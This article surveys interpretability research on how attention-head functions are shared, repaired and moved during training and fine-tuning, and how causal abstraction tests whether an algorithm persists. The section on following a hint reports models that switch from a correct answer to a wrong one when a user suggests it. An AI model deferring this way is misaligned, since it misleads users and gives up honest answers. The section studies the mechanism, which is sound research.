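In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) measured what each induction head can do alone. They trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs on a small matching task. Each sequence contained two images of written characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. The model had to give that image's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model couldn't memorise them.

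The trained model was right 99.99% of the time. When the researchers switched off all but the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer, accuracy was still about 98%. It was also about 98% when they switched off only the strongest, so the other seven could together replace it. Switching off any one of those seven made almost no difference, so by that test alone, all seven would have seemed to do nothing, even though they were working induction heads.

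Singh and colleagues also retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven disabled throughout training. All eight versions learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full model, so any of the heads could have acquired the function. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full model, which suggests that a small advantage in the starting weights can determine which head becomes strongest. But the second-strongest head in the full model was the third slowest alone, so the heads also affect how quickly others learn.

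Redundancy can also change during training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1b closes nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". They measured the contrast, which is the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of an incorrect one. They set the outputs of the eight heads in layer 0 to zero, first one head at a time and then all together.

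| Step | Fall in contrast, all eight ablated | Sum of the eight separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

Without ablation, the contrast was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at the end of training. At step 32,000, ablating any single layer 0 head barely reduced the contrast, but ablating all eight removed most of it. By the end, the single-head effects nearly added up to the joint effect. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time would conclude that the layer 0 heads had become important late in training, although their joint effect had fallen by almost half.

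Setting these heads' outputs to zero probably exaggerates their contribution. On another set of bracket strings, zeroing all eight heads at the end of training lowered the contrast by 1.78, while replacing their outputs with the average for each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the effect there came from removing an average output that later components rely on, rather than information specific to each string. The same could be true at step 32,000.

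### Self-repair when a head is ablated

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of what the model lost. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours models that still work without any one part.

However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. For middle layers, later components made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the top answer's logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still add to it in GPT-2.

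Part of the recovery came from other attention layers. In one example, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more after the researchers ablated attention layer 18. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of the model's 32 layers, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs, and no other head took over the function.

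Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1b. They compared a head's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the right token's logit, with the change in that logit after the ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

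Even some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1b showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP can use their output. The cause must be the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$, before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left:

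$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

As an invented example, suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.51 − 0.2 = 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect, which involves no backup, could account for about 30% of self-repair.

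Later layers also offset earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two outputs. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed the next layer's correction. Some apparent self-repair could therefore be a later layer correcting less because there is less to correct. This can't easily explain the backup name movers, since GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

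In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. If compensation changes during training, the measured effect of ablating a head can change even when the head's own output stays the same.

### Why self-repair is not the same as turnover

Self-repair happens within one run of the model, while the weights stay fixed, and it disappears if the researcher restores the ablated head. In turnover, the weights change over thousands of updates, after which a different head performs the function in the intact model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the two may be related but didn't test this.

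Backup heads could plausibly help a function move between heads during training. Training might weaken a name mover because some other task changes its weights. If backups compensate for most of the weakening, the model's predictions hardly get worse, so later updates do little to restore the name mover. The updates might instead strengthen one of the backups until it copies the name even when no head is ablated.

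Researchers could test whether backup heads become successors in Pythia-160m by ablating L4 H6 shortly before it loses its copy score and recording which heads compensate. If backups do become successors, those heads should contribute more over the next checkpoints. A stronger test would be to hold L4 H6 at zero while training continues. Singh and colleagues built software for such interventions during training, but applied it only to very small models.

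Self-repair can't be the whole explanation, because only later components can respond to an ablation. In Pythia-1b, subject-verb agreement moved from two heads in layer 15 to L13 H7, which runs before them. L13 H7 therefore could not have been a backup for those heads in the way that the backup name movers are backups.

### A toy example with two heads

A small example, which is an illustration and not a model of any real circuit, makes it clearer why training can leave the division of work between heads open. Suppose that each of two heads has a reading weight $u$ and a writing weight $v$ and contributes their product to the output. The task requires a total of 3, so the loss is

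$$L = (u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 - 3)^2$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two heads' contributions. It is zero whether the first and second heads contribute 3 and 0, 2 and 1, or 0 and 3.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. For a head to contribute a positive amount $p$, the smallest possible value of $u^2 + v^2$ is $2p$, reached when both weights equal $\sqrt{p}$. The minimum penalty is therefore proportional to the contribution, so every split of 3 into positive parts has the same minimum total penalty, and weight decay does not favour any of them.

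| Contributions | Minimum sum of squared weights | Sum of squared contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 and −1 | 10 | 17 |

Weight decay discourages the heads from making opposing contributions, as in the last row, but it doesn't determine which head carries out the function. A penalty on the contributions themselves would favour an equal split, as the last column shows.

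Ji and colleagues use singular learning theory, which describes this kind of freedom by the volume of nearby weight settings that give almost the same loss. Their illustration has two weights and an error of $(u+v)^2$, so raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. In the example with two heads there are four weights, and the loss constrains only one combination of them. Weight decay constrains two more by making $u$ and $v$ equal within each head, which leaves only the split between the heads free.

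In a real head, the value and output matrices multiply together much as $u$ and $v$ do. The same reasoning would apply to two heads that attend to the same token and write scaled copies of the same information. But each head also needs query and key weights to attend to that token, and weight decay penalises those too. This extra penalty could favour concentrating the function in one head, but wouldn't determine which one.

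A function that can move between heads won't necessarily do so. If the two contributions start at 0.2 and 0.1, with $u$ and $v$ equal in each head, gradient descent in small steps increases both in proportion until they are near 2 and 1. The split changes later only if something else acts on the heads, such as random differences between batches of training text or another task that uses the same weights.

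### The layers a function can move to

Because layers run in a fixed order, a head that takes over a function must come after the function's inputs and before its readers.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads use signals from heads as late as layer 6 and steer name movers, the earliest of which are in layer 9. A head that took over their function completely would have to be in layer 7 or 8, which leaves 24 of the model's 144 heads. A new name mover would have to be in layers 9 to 11, where all eight backup name movers are. These limits can shift if other steps of the algorithm also move. For instance, if all the name movers were in layer 11, an S-inhibition head could be as late as layer 10.

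Heads in the same layer are the easiest to exchange because they read the same residual stream and the same later components can use their outputs. Subject-verb agreement could move two layers earlier in Pythia-1b because the subject's number was already available to layer 13 and any layer can write to the logits.

A function may also move because of the order of the layers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. At first, heads in both layers separately learned to predict common sequences of tokens. Between steps 8,500 and 50,000, some of these predictions moved from layer 0 to layer 1, while heads in layer 0 began to pass information to those in layer 1.

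One of the receiving heads, L1 H5, specialised in closing brackets. Path patching tested whether it relied on the heads in layer 0. Once the shift had begun, altering what those heads sent to L1 H5 made the model worse at closing nested brackets. By the end of training, the same change had little effect on how well the model closed brackets that weren't nested.

Either layer can predict a simple sequence, but only layer 0 can supply information to the heads of layer 1. The simple predictions may have moved to layer 1 because the layer 0 heads had become useful for supplying that information. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues proposed that the new circuit displaced the simpler predictions, and the timing fits. To test whether the circuit caused the move, researchers would have to block the connection between the layers during training and see whether the predictions stayed in layer 0.

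### Three heads in layer 7

In Pythia-1b's bracket circuit, some heads that once helped later made the result worse. Ji and colleagues ablated three heads in layer 7 one at a time, on strings with two types of bracket. Positive numbers mean that ablating the head lowered the contrast, so the head was helping, and negative numbers mean that ablating it improved the result.

| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
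|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7 H4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| L7 H5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| L7 H2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

L7 H4 helped most at step 1,000, L7 H5 at step 3,000 and L7 H2 at the three later checkpoints. By step 32,000, ablating either L7 H4 or L7 H5 raised the contrast. These changes can't come from the three heads compensating for one another's ablation, because all three are in the same layer and ablating one can't affect the outputs of the others.

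These values are better evidence that the heads' contributions shifted than that one head replaced another. The effect of L7 H4 changed sign three times over the five checkpoints, and L7 H2 was already helping at step 3,000, when L7 H5 had the largest effect. The values also have no error margins, and some are close to zero.

The negative values are some evidence about the cause. In the toy example, weight decay penalises heads that work against each other, so a model trained only on brackets would be unlikely to keep a head that harms bracket matching. But Pythia was trained on ordinary text, in which long strings of brackets are rare. L7 H4 may have become useful for something else and started to harm bracket matching as a side effect. Or it may limit overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues proposed for the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Ablating L7 H4 on ordinary text at the same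 five checkpoints would show whether it became more useful there as it became harmful on brackets.

### Early circuits as scaffolding

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early agreement circuit, which was spread over many components, served as a scaffold for the later, sparser one, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the early neurons and heads would establish a signal for the subject's number. Another head could then learn to use that signal, which is easier than learning the whole computation at once, and the components that were no longer needed would drop out of the circuit.

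The bracket circuit became smaller too. To find how many heads and MLPs it needed, Ji and colleagues started from an ablated model and restored one component at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until the contrast reached 80% of its normal value. This took 24 components at step 1,000, 16 at step 16,000 and 13 at the end of training. The decline fits the scaffold hypothesis, but it would also occur if the early circuit formed first and had no part in building the later one.

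The small model that Singh and colleagues trained gives some reason for doubt. Its extra induction heads made learning faster, but none was essential, since each of the eight heads could learn the task on its own. Pythia's circuits might differ, because they have more steps and the model has to learn them alongside everything else.

Retraining a Pythia model from the beginning, with the heads that led its early agreement circuit held at zero, could distinguish the two possibilities. If those heads serve as a scaffold, the later leading head should take longer to acquire its function or never acquire it. If they only happen to learn first and leave little for other heads to improve, the later head should take over sooner.

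## When the heads stay: fine-tuning and heads that change function

A model can also keep the same heads while its algorithm changes, or keep both. Together with the cases already described, this gives four combinations:

| | Algorithm stays the same | Algorithm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads | Tracking objects in boxes, before and after fine-tuning; following a hint, before and after post-training | Matching images to labels in a two-layer model; perhaps some former induction heads in Pythia |
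| Different heads | IOI in Pythia-160m; subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, in outline | Perhaps learning from examples in the prompt, in the larger Pythia models |

The first row has cases in both columns, so finding the same heads at two checkpoints does not show that the model uses the same algorithm. The IOI and agreement results are evidence against inferring a different algorithm from different heads.

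### Tracking objects after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower set of data. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

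Path patching in Llama-7B identified a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head once for each position in the text where it works. Some heads find the place of box F in the list, others pass that information to the last word, and a third group uses it to attend to and copy the right object. The researchers then ablated every head outside this circuit in all four models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit only |
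|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | the same arithmetic, without the added matrices | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles. Patching in activations from a prompt whose correct object was elsewhere in the list showed that the same heads carried the object's position in all four models.

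In a further test, researchers put the outputs of Goat-7B's object-copying heads into Llama-7B while both models read the same prompt. Llama-7B's accuracy rose to about Goat-7B's level. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than a list of matching head roles, because the rest of Llama-7B could use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. That suggests the two models encode the information in much the same way.

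A new search in Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 heads, 54 of which are also in Llama-7B's circuit. The Jaccard overlap is 54/193, or 0.28, slightly lower than the overlaps Xu found for induction over most of a training run. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. But they had kept 90 candidate heads in Llama-7B before pruning and 200 in Goat-7B, which made a larger circuit more likely in Goat-7B. Llama-7B also reached 77% with only the heads in Goat-7B's circuit, compared with 66% with all its heads, so some of the extra heads were probably useful before fine-tuning.

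The roles of individual heads are less certain than those of the groups. Five heads that copy the object in Llama-7B's circuit are listed in Goat-7B's circuit as passing on the object's position. In FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same data as Goat-7B, four of the five are listed as copying the object, as in Llama-7B. Both groups act at the last word, so the difference may come from the method used to find the circuits rather than from training.

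### Following a hint: swapping attention between checkpoints

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant in several stages. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how post-training affects a common failure in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option after the user adds "I think the answer is B". They tested four kinds of misleading hint, including an irrelevant fact about the wrong option and an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model.

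A few heads account for most of these switches. In three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads produced on the prompt without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

Post-training does not seem to have built this circuit. Most pretrained models already followed hints in plain text, though few could answer questions in a chat format. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, was enough to make it follow them in chat format. Replacing the outputs of the same eight heads that were found in Meta's own post-trained Llama undid 54% to 73% of the new model's switches. Researchers also copied the pretrained query and output weights of six of the main heads into a post-trained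 model, Tulu-3-8B. It then chose the hinted answer on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before, so whatever post-training changed was mostly not in those weights.

The last stage of post-training made hints more effective in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. This stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It follows direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers define susceptibility as the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. On hints of varying strength, the last stage increased susceptibility by about 0.075 in both models.

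To find where the increase came from, Gupta and colleagues exchanged attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after this stage:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same prompt and record the attention weights of every head.
2. Run one checkpoint (the receiver) again, using the attention weights of the other (the donor) in six chosen layers. The receiver's own weights still determine what each head copies and everything else in the model.
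3. Measure the receiver's susceptibility and compute how far it has moved towards the donor's:

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{receiver}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{receiver}}}$$

Suppose a hint raises the probability of the wrong option by 0.30 in the receiver, 0.40 in the donor and 0.37 in the receiver after the swap. Then $M$ is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7.

The six layers were just below the first "reader" head, a head that usually attends most strongly to the letter of the hinted option. "Writer" heads usually attend elsewhere, but replacing their output reverses many switches. The table gives $M$ for user hints such as "I think the answer is B", first with the later checkpoint as the receiver and then with the earlier one.

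| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| The layer with the main writer head | 0.68, 0.64 | no separate writer layer |
| Six middle layers and the writer layer | 0.88, 0.89 | no separate writer layer |
| Three layers with reader heads | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |
| 20 random sets of six layers | all between −0.3 and 0.3 | all between −0.3 and 0.3 |

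Most of the increase therefore comes from where heads in the middle layers attend. The random sets in the last row exclude the middle, reader and writer layers. In an earlier round of controls, two random sets in Tulu included the writer layer and moved susceptibility by 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, so the test failed a rule the researchers had set in advance. The samples are also small, with 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

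The swap also suggests that few heads in the middle layers exchanged functions between the two checkpoints. It gives each head the attention pattern of the head with the same label in the other checkpoint. If many heads had exchanged functions, some would have received a pattern suited to a different function, and the model should have made more mistakes on questions without a hint. With the middle layers swapped, it still answered every such question correctly.

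It is less clear which steps the heads carry out. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller Google model. Replacing the outputs of three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but doing the same to three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and much of the random heads' effect also passed through the writers. So there is good evidence that post-training kept the heads, but weaker evidence that it kept the algorithm.

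### Does post-training leave enough time for turnover?

The heads may have stayed only because post-training is short. Fine-tuning on 200 examples took 50 updates and at most about 410,000 tokens, a fifth of what a Pythia model processes in one training step. Tulu's first post-training stage has 939,000 examples, but even if each had 1,000 tokens, one pass would use less than half the tokens a Pythia model processes between neighbouring checkpoints after step 1,000. By comparison, Pythia-160m's L4 H6, one of the quickest heads to lose a function, kept its high copy score for about 26 billion tokens.

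Token counts understate the amount of training in fine-tuning, which makes more updates per token. The distance the weights move is a fairer measure, and it is also small. By Gupta and colleagues' figures, the reinforcement learning stage changed the weights of Tulu-3-8B by about 0.07%.

Given these numbers, the short length of fine-tuning is enough to explain why the heads stay, without supposing that fine-tuning protects them. A direct test would continue ordinary pretraining from the same starting model until its weights had moved as far as they do in fine-tuning, then compare how many heads changed function in each case. If few did in either, the amount of training would matter more than the kind. Another test would fine-tune a model on tens of billions of tokens and check whether more heads change function.

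### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

A full pretraining run is long enough for a head to change function and still be important. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed heads in seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. They studied few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete the next one. For example, the answer to "hot: cold, small: big, tall:" is "short". An induction head can't find this answer by copying, because "tall" has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

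Earlier work had found that some heads write a compact representation of the task itself, such as "give the opposite". Researchers call it a function vector, because adding it to the model's activations makes the model perform the task without any examples. A head's function-vector score measures its contribution to this effect:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
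3. Insert the average output into the shuffled prompt and measure how much the model's output for the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads with the highest function-vector scores at the end of training had first been strong induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt classified the top 2% of heads by each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, and averaged each head's function-vector score over 37 tasks with 100 prompts per task.

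They found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads, since the final induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training. Such a change was unlikely anyway, because function-vector scores rose only about 15,000 steps after the induction heads had formed.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. These heads may perform induction early in training and stop when they learn something more useful. Or they may still perform induction as well as the new function, and their induction scores fall only because they now attend to other things too. In that case, they would be a weaker example of heads changing function.

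Their argument against it comes from ablation. Removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, so function-vector heads don't seem to depend on induction. But in most models, a typical function-vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In Pythia-6.9b, which has 1,024 heads, a head at the 95th percentile ranks about 51st, well outside the top 20 excluded from the ablation. The ablated heads could therefore include some that perform both functions. However, most heads score close to zero for induction, so even a high-ranking head may have very little induction left.

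Ablating a former induction head at an early and a late checkpoint, on both repeated sequences and few-shot prompts, would help distinguish the two explanations. Such a test is needed because the OLMoE head lost its induction pattern but still mattered for induction as a duplicate-token head.

Both the heads and the algorithm may also change in few-shot learning. In the finished models with more than a billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt examined, ablating induction heads that were not also function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Yet accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads emerged. If the early accuracy depended on induction, the models later switched to a different method, carried out largely by different heads. Seven of the 12 finished models had no head that ranked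 among both the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did not ablate heads at the early checkpoints, so the early role of induction is a guess based on timing.

### One strategy gives way to another in a two-layer model

A small model provides the clearest case of the same heads serving a different algorithm. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used much the same task as in their earlier study of induction heads, which was to label a third image of a written character after two labelled ones. This time each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two labelled images was always of the same kind as the third. This allows two strategies:

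- In-context strategy: find the image that matches the third one, then copy the label beside it.
- Memory-based strategy: recall which label belongs to the third image, find that label in the sequence, and copy it.

The in-context and memory-based strategies both give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. Singh and colleagues also tested sequences with the two labels swapped. On these, the in-context strategy gives the label shown beside the matching image, while the memory-based strategy gives the label learned in training. The model mostly used the in-context strategy at first. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the memory-based strategy was dominant.

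The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, while the second-layer heads kept much the same job of attending from the third image to a label and copying it. With previous-token attention, each label's position carries information about the image before it, so the second layer can find a label by its image. After the switch, the second layer can find a label only by the label's own identity.

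Two experiments support this account. Giving checkpoints from after the circuit first formed the second-layer weights from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour. Freezing the first layer at any of several points in training nearly stopped any further change of strategy. A researcher who identified the algorithm by its second-layer heads would have missed this change.

The shared layer also helped the model learn. On data that only the in-context strategy could solve, a new model made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the final second-layer weights from the original run, even though that run had ended with the other strategy. Yao and colleagues suspect that early circuits provide similar help in subject-verb agreement, though Singh and colleagues' model had only 16 heads and no MLPs.

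Whether the strategy changed depended on the data. The in-context strategy persisted when the matching image was an exact copy of the third image instead of another drawing of the same character. Using exact copies also preserved the strategy in a 12-layer model.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Researchers can study heads separately from the algorithms they carry out by comparing two tasks in one trained model, with no further training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

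Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with heads that copy one of several candidates, but they guide those heads differently. In IOI, S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the object in the question. Blocking the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

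The two circuits had 25 heads in common. Four appeared only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit, so the Jaccard overlap was 25/32, or 0.78. That is more than twice the overlap Xu found between early and late induction heads in any of the three models. So two circuits that differ in their middle step can overlap more than the sets of heads that perform a single function at two checkpoints.

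These are two algorithms or two versions of one, depending on how we describe them. Both use a repetition to choose which word to copy, but only the IOI circuit suppresses the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues emphasise what the circuits share and give evidence that it matters. The four heads found only in the IOI circuit were also active on Colored Objects, but they did not favour the right colour. Adjusting them to work as they do in IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the copying heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

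Two tasks can also share heads because they share a single step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and a version of it in ordinary language use some of the same heads. Both tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so the overlap could come from how the model weighs the evidence or only from how it produces the answer.

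## Criteria for calling two computations the same algorithm

Whether a model uses the same algorithm for IOI and Colored Objects depends on how finely we describe the algorithm. The same is true when we compare one model at two checkpoints. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method that programmers can implement in many ways. Adam is a more specific version with its own rule for updating the weights, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Two programs can therefore both run stochastic gradient descent even if only one runs Adam.

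### Three descriptions of the IOI algorithm

"Suppress the repeated name, copy the other" is a broad description of how GPT-2 small solves IOI. It can be made more specific in two steps:

- **Broad:** suppress attention to the repeated name and copy the other.
- **Medium:** find the position where the repeated name first occurred, suppress attention to that position, and copy the other name.
- **Fine:** find that position through the token that follows it, as induction heads do, then suppress and copy as in the medium description.

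The table shows whether the algorithm stays the same under each description.

| Change during training | Broad | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different head copies the name | same | same | same |
| The model finds the first occurrence directly, as duplicate-token heads do | same | same | different |
| The model suppresses attention using the name's identity instead of its position | same | different | different |
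| The model suppresses the most recent name, repeated or not | different | different | different |

No level of description is the correct one, but the extremes are useless for studying training. Any two checkpoints with the same answers use the same algorithm if only the answers matter, and every training step produces a new algorithm if every weight matters. A claim of persistence therefore needs to state its level. The three-ratio test on Pythia uses roughly the broad level, since it counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, the description "detect the number, move it, use it" held throughout training. If the description split the last step in two, the possible extra stage would count as a change of algorithm.

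Researchers should choose the level of detail at which they compare computations before they look at the results. Otherwise they can nearly always find a description broad enough that the algorithm counts as having persisted, or detailed enough that it counts as having changed.

### Swapping activations to test a description

Causal abstraction is a way to test a description against a network's activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use it as follows:

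1. Write the algorithm as a high-level model, which is a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one.
2. Map each variable to some of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Run it on the base again, with the activations for one variable replaced by those from the source.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.

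A simple high-level model of IOI has one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. The model outputs the second name if the variable is "first", and the first name if it is "second". Suppose the base is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the source is "When Alice and Robert went to the store, Robert gave a drink to". The variable is "first" in the base and "second" in the source. If the source's value replaces the base's, the high-level model outputs "John" instead of "Mary". The network agrees only if its output changes in the same way after the swap. "John" is the wrong answer to the base and doesn't appear in the source, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

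Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{s \to b} = H_{s \to b}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of base and source pairs. $N_{s \to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, $H_{s \to b}$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if not. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. The informative pairs are those where the swap should change the answer.

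### Why the mapping matters

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show that a poor mapping can hide a correct algorithm. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. Its two hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Its output is correct for all four input pairs.

Suppose we map $x_1$ to $h_1$ and $x_2$ to $h_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should give "true". But $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small, so the network outputs "false". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 93.75%. Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, and rotating the pair by 20 degrees separates them again. If we map the variables to the rotated values instead, every swap succeeds.

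Yao and colleagues found the number direction in L13 H7 with distributed alignment search, which learns such a rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and "false" for A, B, C, C, where only one does. They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

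| Inner variables of the high-level model | Best IIA, first hidden layer of 16 neurons |
|---|---|
| whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does | 100% |
| whether the first pair matches | 90% |
| the identity of the first object | 52% |

These scores are the best of three fits, measured on the data used for fitting, and chance is about 50%. IIA can therefore distinguish algorithms that give identical answers. The first two models don't conflict, since the second is a less detailed version of the first. When the researchers searched for groups of individual neurons instead of rotated directions, the best IIA for the first model was only 60%.

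A perfect score at one level can hide a different computation at a finer level. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model, BERT, that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 100%. But the activations for that variable split almost perfectly (98%) into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. At that layer, the model seems to have stored the two words together without yet computing how they were related. The same kind of split failed in the network that compares pairs, which had computed whether the objects matched.

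### Using one high-level model at every checkpoint

To test persistence, a researcher could keep the high-level model fixed and fit a new mapping between it and the network at each checkpoint. If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stays high while the mapped activations come from different heads, the same high-level description still fits the network. This test doesn't require sorting heads into types first, so it needs no threshold for what counts as a name mover.

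Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They used the one-variable model of IOI described above and fitted mappings to a middle layer of Pythia-410m at several points in training. Some mappings were linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search, and others were reversible neural networks with up to eight layers.

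With the eight-layer mapping, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training, when the weights were random. The model began to learn IOI only at about step 3,000. High IIA with this mapping therefore cannot show whether the model uses the algorithm.

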